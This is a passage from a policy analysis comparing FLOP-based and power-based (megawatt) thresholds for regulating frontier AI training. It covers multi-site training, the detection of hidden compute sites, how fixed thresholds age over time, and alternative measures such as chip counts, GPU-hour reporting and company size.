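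Companies are now building links between data centres over much longer distances. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire reports are about 700 miles apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an executive calls this "a network of sites supporting that one job". According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the dedicated network can also move fine-tuning, RL and synthetic data generation between sites. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

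Developers split training runs across sites mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs use well over 100 MW, and they expect power shortages to push more developers towards using several sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of splitting a 10 GW run across ten sites of about 1 GW, each easier to supply. *PowerScale* (2026) proposes adding sites to a run because they have spare power.

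Researchers at public institutions have other reasons to split training across sites. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small language model across supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands, because users could not get enough time on any single machine. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that three American nuclear weapons laboratories further trained Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters across their sites, while keeping each laboratory's data where it was. They later used the same system on classified machines.

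None of these developers was trying to avoid a power limit, and each of the commercial sites would exceed 100 MW on its own. But the same techniques work at smaller sites. Three 60 MW sites of H100s could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 28 days if splitting the work between sites caused no slowdown, and a law with a 100 MW threshold would cover none of them. The cluster rule in Biden's order had the same weakness, because it applied only to machines in a single data centre.

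A developer that splits a 10²⁶ FLOP run among three sites could stay under a site power limit without hiding anything. It must still count all 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could stay under a FLOP limit only by failing to report part of the work.

### Rules that add up sites

A law can close this gap by treating several sites as one, but it has to define which sites belong together.

Adding up power by owner is the easiest test to apply. Australia's proposed threshold of 150 MW across all of an operator's sites does this, and a government can check it against company records. It would also cover a cloud company that had twenty ordinary 10 MW buildings and did no frontier training. A developer that rented 60 MW from each of three landlords could use 180 MW without any landlord reaching 150 MW.

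A second possibility is to add up sites on the same network. The MIRI draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, a network lets them run jobs together, or the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. This would correctly count Microsoft's Fairwater sites as one cluster. But Parshall notes that nobody can enforce a limit on link speed when the chips are sold. Kryś and colleagues also report that newer training methods can cut the communication between copies of a model by a factor of up to 500, so a speed limit that works today may soon be too high.

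The law could also add up the power of all the sites used for the same model. That total is closest to what a safety regulator wants to know, but electricity meters can't show which sites were used for which model. The regulator would need the developer to provide that information, and could ask the same developer for the FLOP total.

Cloud companies could instead keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal for each company to raise a warning when its count reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. On Heim's assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, so a warning at half that threshold would come at 40 million. If a customer divided the run equally among four companies, each would count only 20 million. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and expect it to be hard to detect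 unless cloud companies share information. A developer that trains on its own chips would not appear in these counts.

All of these tests assume that someone is in charge of the run. Volunteers and small companies have pooled chips on different continents to train models of about 10 billion parameters over the ordinary internet. Kryś and colleagues found that these models performed worse than others of the same size, and no project had yet fully removed central coordination. If one did, a regulator would struggle to find anyone to hold responsible under either a FLOP rule or a power rule.

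### Finding sites that nobody declared

A developer could conceal training by using sites that the regulator doesn't know about. Rahman found that training spread over small sites could pass existing thresholds, with hardware costing $31 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Parshall asked whether a government could find such sites through the electricity grid, assuming a treaty like MIRI's, under which inspectors already monitor every declared site.

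The smallest site Parshall considered has 16 H100s, the size at which the draft treaty would require registration. Its load would be about 26 kW, a little more than the 24 kW calculated earlier, because Parshall allows more power for cooling.

Parshall rules out homes because that load would take up half or more of the capacity of the transformer that typically serves a few houses, and a house would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

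Shops and offices can draw that much, but most close at night, so their load factor is much lower than a training site's. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly average above 90% of their peak. A training site with its own meter would therefore be easy to notice if the utility or the government looked.

British Columbia offers a precedent for detecting hidden power use. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20–40 kW, which would mean about 4,000 farms at the peak. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and used about 9,000 measuring points to compare the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded. Theft fell by more than 80%.

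The precedent is encouraging but not a close match. BC Hydro credits the reduction to its whole smart-meter programme, and theft was already falling before the utility began comparing readings across the network. The growers were also stealing, which left a gap between the power supplied and the power billed. A hidden computing site that paid for its electricity would leave no such gap. Searching customers' records also raises legal objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued after Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high consumption.

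A site hidden behind a larger customer's meter is much harder to find, and for these Parshall relies on random inspections. The study assumes that a load would escape notice if the host's average load was at least five times as large, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for the smallest sites. The number of inspections needed is:

inspections = possible hosts × [1 − (1 − chance of success)^(1 ÷ number of hidden sites)]

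To have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, inspectors would need to carry out about 30,000 inspections a year if a run used 10 hidden sites, and about 3,500 if it used 100. Larger training runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding any one site exposes the run.

| Size of hidden run | Inspections a year, smallest sites | Inspections a year, if inspectors don't know the size of the sites |
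|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 24,000 | about 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 2,600 | about 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 270 | about 800 |

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, which Parshall uses as a yardstick for what a government can manage. Only the smallest runs in the table would require close to that many. The table's figures hold only if an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If half of those visits failed, the number of inspections for the smallest sites would double, to about 48,000 a year at 10²⁵ FLOP.

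The study leaves out electricity that a site generates itself, as xAI's sites did near Memphis. Parshall also assumes that the government can trust measurements from its own grid, so the method would be of little use against a foreign government hiding the sites. More efficient chips would make each site's load smaller and harder to notice.

### Cost and detection under each unit

| Way of staying under the limit | Which limit | Cost to the developer | What a regulator could detect |
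|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | FLOP | Research, or a wait of some months | Nothing unlawful |
| Favourable accounting | FLOP | Almost nothing | The choices, by auditing records |
| False report | FLOP | Legal risk | A mismatch with cloud bills or energy use |
| Longer run | Site power | Delay | The site, but no breach |
| Several smaller sites | Site power | Network links and some lost efficiency | Each site, but not the shared job |
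| Another country | Site power | Moving the work | Little, without that country's help |
| Hidden small sites | Both | Rises steeply with the size of the run | More as the run grows |

A developer can easily and lawfully stay under a FLOP limit only if it can make a good enough model with less training. It can lawfully stay under a site power limit while training exactly the same model, which is a more serious flaw in a rule about models. Limiting each operator's total power would make the two limits closer in this respect, but a developer could still get around it by renting from several operators.

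Hiding a training run is expensive under either unit. A tenfold increase in FLOP raises the cost of an ordinary run about tenfold, but by Rahman's figures, the hardware cost of a hidden run rises more than 120-fold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Few companies would build a secret network of sites to avoid the testing and reporting duties in European or Californian law. They would have a much stronger incentive to do so under a treaty that banned large training runs.

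How much detection is enough depends on the penalty. Parshall uses a simple formula in which a rational developer cheats if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

California's highest penalty is $1 million per violation. If a developer expected to gain $100 million from a violation, the formula gives 100 ÷ 101, so the fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above 99%. With a penalty of $100 million, the chance would only need to be above 50%.

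## How would each unit have aged since 2020?

The effect of a fixed limit changes as chips and training methods improve and budgets grow, even if no developer tries to avoid the limit. This section illustrates how much with a hypothetical regulator who set one threshold in FLOP and another in megawatts in 2020 and never revised either.

### Two thresholds from 2020

The natural reference point that year was GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published figures for its training run, most of which OpenAI had measured itself. The run occupied 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips for 14.8 days, performed 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and used 1,287 MWh. Each chip drew an average of 330 watts, including its share of the server, and the data centre's PUE was 1.10:

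run power = 10,000 × 330 W × 1.10 = 3.6 MW

If the regulator set each threshold at ten times GPT-3's figure, duties would apply to models above 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and to sites above 36 MW of sustained power.

The megawatt threshold depends on which measure of GPT-3's power the regulator multiplied. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's model database and finds that the record power draw of a training run has grown about twentyfold since GPT-3, to more than 100 MW. That implies at least 5 MW for GPT-3, which is higher than the measured average, probably because Epoch AI estimates a run's power from the peak capacity of its hardware. Using that figure, the threshold would have been at least 50 MW. The calculations below use the measured average, which gives a threshold of 36 MW.

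### How soon models and sites passed them

In the next table, only the GPT-3 figures come from measurements. The others are estimates.

| End of | Largest known run (FLOP) | Highest known run power | Largest AI site | Models above 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | AI sites above 36 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 3.6 MW | not tracked | 0 | not tracked |
| 2021 | 9 × 10²³ (Megatron-Turing) | below 22 MW | not tracked | 0 | not tracked |
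| 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | below 22 MW | not tracked | 0 | not tracked |
| 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 22 MW (GPT-4) | not tracked | at least 4 | not tracked |
| 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 25 MW (Llama 3.1) | 150 MW (Colossus 1) | at least 21 | at least 6 |
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 150 MW (Grok 3 and 4) | 700 MW (New Carlisle) | at least 33 | about 25 |
| November 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 150 MW (Grok 3 and 4) | 1,700 MW (Colossus 2) | more than 33 | about 40 |

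The training FLOP totals for 2021 and 2022 come from applying the design formula to the models' parameters and training tokens. Later totals come from Epoch AI. Most of the power figures for training runs are peak capacity figures from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute.

The model counts come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which stops in mid-2025. They are minimums, because they leave out every model between 3.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Epoch AI labels nine of its 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred the training compute from test scores. When it tested that method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This uncertainty can decide whether a rule applies. Epoch AI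 estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, while EPRI suggests roughly 2 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

The site counts come from Epoch AI's dated record of each site's H100-equivalents. They include any site with at least 37,000, the number 36 MW would support at the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site with a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later, so earlier years are blank, and dates after mid-2026 are projections. The full dataset now covers 99 sites and omits many smaller ones.

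Epoch AI's pages differ on which site is largest. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, put New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW of computing power and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. Epoch AI's main page on the dataset lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, ahead of New Carlisle. The table uses the higher figure for Colossus 2 and adds 40% for cooling and other overheads.

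The FLOP threshold would have lasted less than three years. PaLM, a Google model from April 2022, came within about 20% of it. GPT-4 exceeded it nearly sevenfold in March 2023, and by mid-2025 at least 33 models were above it. Epoch AI could not confidently place another 22 below 10²⁵ FLOP, and many more would have fallen between the threshold of 3.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. By then the regulator would have been reviewing models from Mistral, Zhipu and Aramco that were well behind the frontier.

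Training runs would have crossed the megawatt threshold later than the FLOP threshold. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 both stayed below 36 MW. The first run in the table to exceed it is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4 crossed the FLOP threshold.

Different growth rates explain the delay. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. EPRI puts growth in the peak power of frontier runs at 2.2-fold. At those rates, a tenfold margin lasts about 17 months in FLOP and nearly three years in megawatts. EPRI connects the two with a simple formula:

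growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

With compute growing fourfold a year, runs lengthening by 26% and chips becoming 40% more efficient, the formula gives power growth of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27-fold a year.

The same relation holds between two actual runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310,000 MWh. If xAI used 100,000 chips, the run lasted about 102 days and drew an average of 126 MW.

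| | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600-fold |
| Average power | 3.6 MW | 126 MW | 35-fold |
| Run length | 14.8 days | 102 days | 7-fold |
| FLOP per joule | 68 billion | 450 billion | 6.6-fold |

The first growth factor is the product of the last three, apart from rounding. A regulator looking only at megawatts would have seen a 35-fold increase while training FLOP grew 1,600-fold. EPRI says it is unclear how many chips were online when xAI trained Grok 4. If there were 200,000, the estimated average power would double and the estimated run length would halve, with the same FLOP.

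However, a megawatt threshold applies to sites, and a site can exceed it without hosting any large run. The number of AI sites above 36 MW rose from at least six to about 40 in less than two years. Large cloud data centres and bitcoin mines would have been over the threshold from the start. A single site can also do far more than one could in 2020. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, and expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do so more than 225 times a month by the end of 2027.

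### What a developer can do below each threshold

A threshold can also become too loose as developers learn to build equally capable models without reaching it. On Epoch AI's capability index, the original GPT-4 scores 125.8, while two small models, Microsoft's phi-4 from December 2024 and Google's Gemma 3 27B from March 2025, both score about 130.7. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the design formula. Gemma 3 27B trained on about 14 trillion tokens, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

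So both would have been under the 2020 threshold, which GPT-4 had exceeded nearly sevenfold. Phi-4's developers used about a 25th of GPT-4's training compute 21 months later, an improvement of 6.3-fold a year, close to the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because phi-4's total excludes the compute that OpenAI's GPT-4o used to write phi-4's synthetic data. The uncertainty ranges for the three scores also overlap.

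Better training methods loosen a megawatt threshold as much as they loosen a FLOP threshold, since a training run that needs fewer FLOP also needs less electricity. A megawatt threshold also loosens if a site uses more efficient chips or runs for longer.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, benefited from all three. EPRI reports that it matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on standard tests with around 10% as much training compute, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just over the 2020 FLOP threshold. Training it drew about 3 MW, which is less than GPT-3 used and a twelfth of the megawatt threshold.

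Under the H100 assumptions in the earlier worked example, a site at the 100 MW threshold could achieve 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s today.

1. A 36 MW site achieves 36% of that, or 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
2. In 14.8 days, the length of the GPT-3 run, it performs 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 2020 hardware, the same power and time would have produced 3.1 × 10²⁴, so better hardware accounts for a factor of 3.3.
3. In 142 days it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. That run is 9.6 times as long.

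Multiplying the two factors shows that the site could perform 32 times as many FLOP as the threshold the same regulator set for models on the same day. With Vera Rubin chips, the site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 57 days and 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 142 days. A 142-day run is slightly longer than Parshall's limit but well within Epoch AI's.

Even in 2020, the megawatt threshold had a weakness: it did not account for run length. A 36 MW site of V100s that ran for 120 days instead of 14.8 would have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4's training later required.

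Current growth rates give a similar result over six years:

| Change | Yearly rate | Over six years | Loosens a FLOP threshold | Loosens a megawatt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | 6-fold | 47,000-fold | yes | yes |
| More FLOP per joule | 1.4-fold | 7.5-fold | no | yes |
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 7.5-fold | no | yes |
| All that apply | | | 47,000-fold | 2.6 million-fold |

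The totals in the last row are illustrative. They are based on the sixfold rate holding from 2020, though Ho and colleagues estimated that rate mostly from recent models. The older threefold estimate gives totals of about 730 and 41,000. Under either assumption, a megawatt threshold loosens 57 times as much as a FLOP threshold, because that ratio depends only on chips and run length. The H100 calculation gave 32 and the Rubin version gives 79, so 57 is a reasonable middle figure.

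Several sources support an energy efficiency improvement of about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, and EPRI gives a range of 26–40%. NVIDIA's B200 performs 62% more FLOP per joule than the H100, released two years earlier, which is an improvement of 27% a year. Google's TPU v6 improved on its predecessor by 67% in just over a year.

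Site data support the same rate. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, has doubled every ten. These rates imply that a megawatt supports about 1.43 times as much computing each year as it did the year before.

Run length can't keep growing at its past rate. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but EPRI says runs now exceed 100 days and expects them to lengthen by only 10–20% a year. EPRI also expects chip efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year, where the higher figure assumes that developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. On those forecasts, better chips and longer runs would together multiply the training compute possible under a fixed megawatt threshold by 1.5 to 1.8 a year, compared with about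 2 in the recent past. Neither would affect a FLOP threshold.

### Thresholds from 2023

The second test starts from two real thresholds, the 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's order and the 10²⁵ FLOP that EU negotiators agreed on two months later. GPT-4 provides the conversion to megawatts, as GPT-3 did for 2020. Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster with a peak draw of 22 MW. At the same ratio, 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to 10.5 MW and 10²⁶ FLOP to 105 MW.

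| Threshold | Above it at the end of 2023 | Above it on the latest figures | Largest 120-day run below it on Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 models | at least 33 models (mid-2025) | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10.5 MW | not tracked | most large data centres | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | no models | about 30 models (projected for the start of 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 105 MW | not tracked | about 30 AI sites | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

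The 10.5 MW threshold would never have worked as a filter, since the average American data centre draws 23 MW. The 105 MW threshold covers about as many sites today as Biden's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is likely to cover models. But a developer could now repeat Grok 4, the largest known training run, in about 98 days at a site just below 105 MW. The site would face no duties, even though the run would use five times Biden's FLOP threshold.

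The projection of 30 models comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its analysts projected each year's largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and run length. They assumed that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest run, would be distributed as it was between 2010 and 2024, and counted how many models exceeded each threshold. Their median projection is 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

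In the conservative scenario for 2030, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and 61 models exceed the threshold. In the aggressive scenario, spending reaches $1 trillion and 528 models exceed it. The counts include only notable models, meaning those that set records, attract many citations or are widely used, and they treat all versions of one pretrained model as a single model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

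The projection's median for 2026 now seems too high. It assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. But according to Epoch AI, the largest known run is still Grok 4, from July 2025, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed at or below 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger undisclosed runs may exist.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that companies have paused because they want their experiments to identify the best training method before they commit to a long and costly run. Grok 4 may show what happens when a company commits too early. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

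Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its projection of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, because it found little evidence of how better methods affect spending. If developers improve their methods and keep their runs small, fewer models will exceed that threshold than projected. The regulator's workload would stay manageable, but more of the strongest models would be exempt. A regulator who reviewed the threshold only by counting the models above it would conclude that it was working well.

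### Ways to update a threshold

Whether a regulator should raise or lower a threshold over time depends on its aim. It would have to lower the threshold as methods improve to keep covering a fixed level of danger, but raise it as training runs grow to keep covering only the leading models. The next table shows where each aim would put the 2023 thresholds at the end of 2026.

| Threshold in 2023 | To cover the same capability | To keep pace with the largest known run |
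|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 105 MW | 65 kW | about 700 MW |

The middle column divides by six for each year to account for better methods, and the megawatt row also allows for better chips and longer runs. Using the threefold rate instead would give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.5 MW. The right-hand column uses the tenfold growth in training FLOP from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 4 and the nearly sevenfold growth in power from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

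A threshold of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be burdensome, since Epoch AI counts at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. But a regulator could still apply it to AI developers alone. A threshold of 65 kW equals the power draw of five H100 servers with cooling, and many offices and shops draw as much. Lowering a megawatt threshold to keep covering the same capability would therefore soon cover buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

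Erben and colleagues advise regulators against using a FLOP threshold to track a fixed capability, because improving methods make that increasingly difficult. They would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews and continuing advice from expert groups. Based on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the EU would have had to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to cover 20 models instead of 33, assuming all eight models without a numerical estimate were above the new threshold.

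The EU has the quickest legal procedure for such a change. The Commission's delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, the AI Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, even if the FLOP figure stays the same.

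A California state department reassesses the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold every year, but it can only recommend changes, and only the legislature can make them. Even if the legislature acted promptly every year, the threshold would go out of date between revisions. At current rates, within twelve months a developer could match, without exceeding the threshold, a model that had needed six times the FLOP threshold or nearly twelve times the megawatt threshold. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress have a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

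A third method is an index, a formula that moves the threshold automatically. The law could, for example, cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. This would steady the regulator's workload. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 has 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run, compared with 235 above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

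Applied to past models, the index would have moved in large jumps:

| Date | Largest known run | Threshold at one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| End of 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| December 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The threshold would have risen ninefold when xAI released Grok 3. The rule would have stopped covering GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B that day, though they had not changed. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list would have been above the new threshold, including Grok 3. One company's unusually large training run would have exempted most of its competitors. Basing the threshold on the average of the five largest runs would make these jumps smaller, and the law could keep applying to any model it had once covered.

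An index also needs a reliable figure for the largest run, but developers disclose least about their largest runs. A megawatt index has an advantage because analysts can estimate the largest site's power from satellite images and permits without its owner's help. A threshold at one tenth of Colossus 2's peak power would be about 170 MW today. However, Epoch AI's two November figures for that site differ by 300 MW of power for computing, so choosing between them would move the threshold by about 40 MW. The index would also track the site's power, not its computing. If the largest site and every site below the threshold switched to chips that were twice as efficient and kept their power the same, their computing would double but the threshold would stay at 170 MW.

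## Would using both units, or a different one, work better?

A law could use both units, with FLOP for rules about models and megawatts for rules about sites. Other proposals would replace both with a different measure, such as the number of chips, the purpose of the computing, the size of the company or the performance of the model.

### Megawatts for sites, FLOP for models

Under a two-part rule, any site with AI chips and more than a set power capacity would have to register. Its operator would declare the number and type of chips and name the companies using them. Inspectors could visit and install a fast power meter. Any developer whose model exceeded a training FLOP threshold would have to test it for dangerous abilities and list the sites where they trained it. Power capacity suits the site rule better than sustained power, because regulators can learn a site's capacity from permits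 before it opens.

The list of sites connects the two parts, because site records would show how many chip-hours a developer used, which sets an upper limit on the FLOP in its models. Biden's order paired models with clusters in a similar way, but cluster owners only had to file a report.

Suppose sites must register at 100 MW and models must be tested at 10²⁵ FLOP. A gigawatt site that only serves customers would have to register, but it would not trigger any model testing. Registration would still be worthwhile because the site could switch to training, and with H100s at 35% utilisation it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days. A fast meter might reveal such a run, but it would not show whether the site was also producing RL attempts or synthetic data, since that work is also inference.

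A 20 MW site of Vera Rubin chips would be too small to register, but it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days, as much as most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models needed. A model trained there would still need testing, but regulators would depend on the developer to report its FLOP honestly, because inspectors would not have the site's records. Unregistered sites like this would also undermine Plan A, a framework cited by backslashN that would make better training methods public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them.

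The third case is the 10²⁶ FLOP run split across three 60 MW sites of H100s, which a 100 MW threshold would miss. With a lower threshold, the register would show about 118,000 chips running for 28 days, or 80 million chip-hours. A developer that declared only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then have to explain what the other chips were used for. This works only if operators name their tenants, since each site could have a different owner.

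| Case | Megawatts alone (100 MW) | FLOP alone (10²⁵) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW site serving customers | Covers the site | No duties | Site registers, no new tests |
| 20 MW site training at 10²⁶ FLOP | Misses it | Tests, on the developer's word | Tests, with site records if the line is below 20 MW |
| One run across three 60 MW sites | Misses it | Tests, on the developer's word | Tests, with site records if the line is below 60 MW |

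Lowering the registration line to 10 MW would fix the second and third cases. A Rubin site just under 10 MW would need nearly seven months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, longer than Parshall's estimate of the longest worthwhile run. If chips keep improving by 40% a year, that time will drop to about three and a half months within two years, so the line would have to keep moving down. A 10 MW line would include many ordinary data centres, so the rule needs the condition about AI chips. Registration is also much less work than testing, so requiring it of a harmless site would burden the operator little.

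The two-part rule mainly makes FLOP reports easier to check. It does not address capable models that need few training FLOP, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would fall below both thresholds.

### Counting chips

Treaty drafts often count hardware. MIRI's, for example, has a registration threshold of 16 H100s. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global registry that follows chips from the factory to the data centre, with identity checks on buyers. They would also build limits into the hardware, including FLOP caps, licences that control a chip's use and fixed cluster configurations.

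The best argument for H100-equivalents is that they remove the largest error in a megawatt rule, which comes from differences in efficiency between chips. A register could also track an owner's chips across many small sites, which an electricity meter can't do.

A chip count's main weakness is that it measures a company's capacity but not how that capacity is used. A company could use 5,000 H100s to answer customers' queries or to train a biological model. The count also depends on the number format that defines an H100-equivalent, and slow memory can keep a chip far below its peak speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave memory and network speed to secondary checks, because these speeds vary too much to make a clear trigger. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready.

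### Counting GPU-hours by purpose

A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies report how they divide theirs:

1. The company logs every job, with its GPU-hours, chip type, dates and the person or account responsible. For inference, the log also records whether the output feeds into training.
2. Software and staff sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how many chips sat idle.
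3. The company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, 64% of a company's computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 2% to customer use that later becomes training data. Idle chips make up 7%, and misuse monitoring and other research take 4% each. A limit could cut the share for capabilities, counting the 2% that produces training data, from 66% to 20%.

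Counting chip-hours covers the experiments, RL attempts, synthetic data and AI research agents that a model's FLOP total can omit. It also needs no estimate of utilisation, because an hour counts the same however hard the chip works.

The labels would be hard to check. Dean and Larsen would choose the 30 projects at random, in proportion to the computing each used. If a tenth of the computing labelled "non-capabilities" were really capabilities work, the chance that the sample included some of it would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. A reader would also have to recognise a disguised project from the company's own description of it.

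Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't verify a slowdown against companies determined to cheat. They argue that extra audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure, though that figure is an estimate, not a trial result. They worry most about mislabelled projects and computing that a company uses outside its own logs. Even a small error could matter at the largest companies. If 6% of the computing at a company with a million H100s went unreported, those 60,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in eight weeks.

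A limit on the share of computing used for capabilities research also loosens as a company buys chips. A company held to 20% instead of 66% could do as much of this research as before once its total computing had grown 3.3-fold. That would take about a year if the total doubled every seven months, as the record for a single site has. The company could also move its chips back to research as soon as the limit ended, which would cause a sudden jump in progress.

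California may try a version of this. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they split computing between research, risk reduction and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing used to build more capable systems, after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter, which would help with the growth problem. The legislature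 has not yet considered the bill.

### The size of the company

A law could choose which companies to cover by something other than computing, such as their spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) includes sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

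Part of their case is that FLOP is becoming harder to define. They ask whether a run that fails and restarts counts twice, and whether the total for a model that keeps learning after release should include all the computing it ever uses. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a better design, which the developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. A law would have to state whether the second model is also covered because of the first.

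They also argue that many risks aren't tied to a particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. They compare AI developers to banks, where one process failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators approve drugs one by one because a pill already on the shelf doesn't usually change with the firm's behaviour.

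Spending is also easy to audit, and a high threshold spares startups, but spending is only loosely linked to danger. At Heim's rental price, $1 billion would buy about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that put a tenth of its budget into final training runs, as OpenAI roughly did in 2024, would reach a $1 billion threshold after using only 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on those runs. If we ignore salaries, a company that copied others' methods and skipped the experiments could train with up to ten times as much before the law applied.

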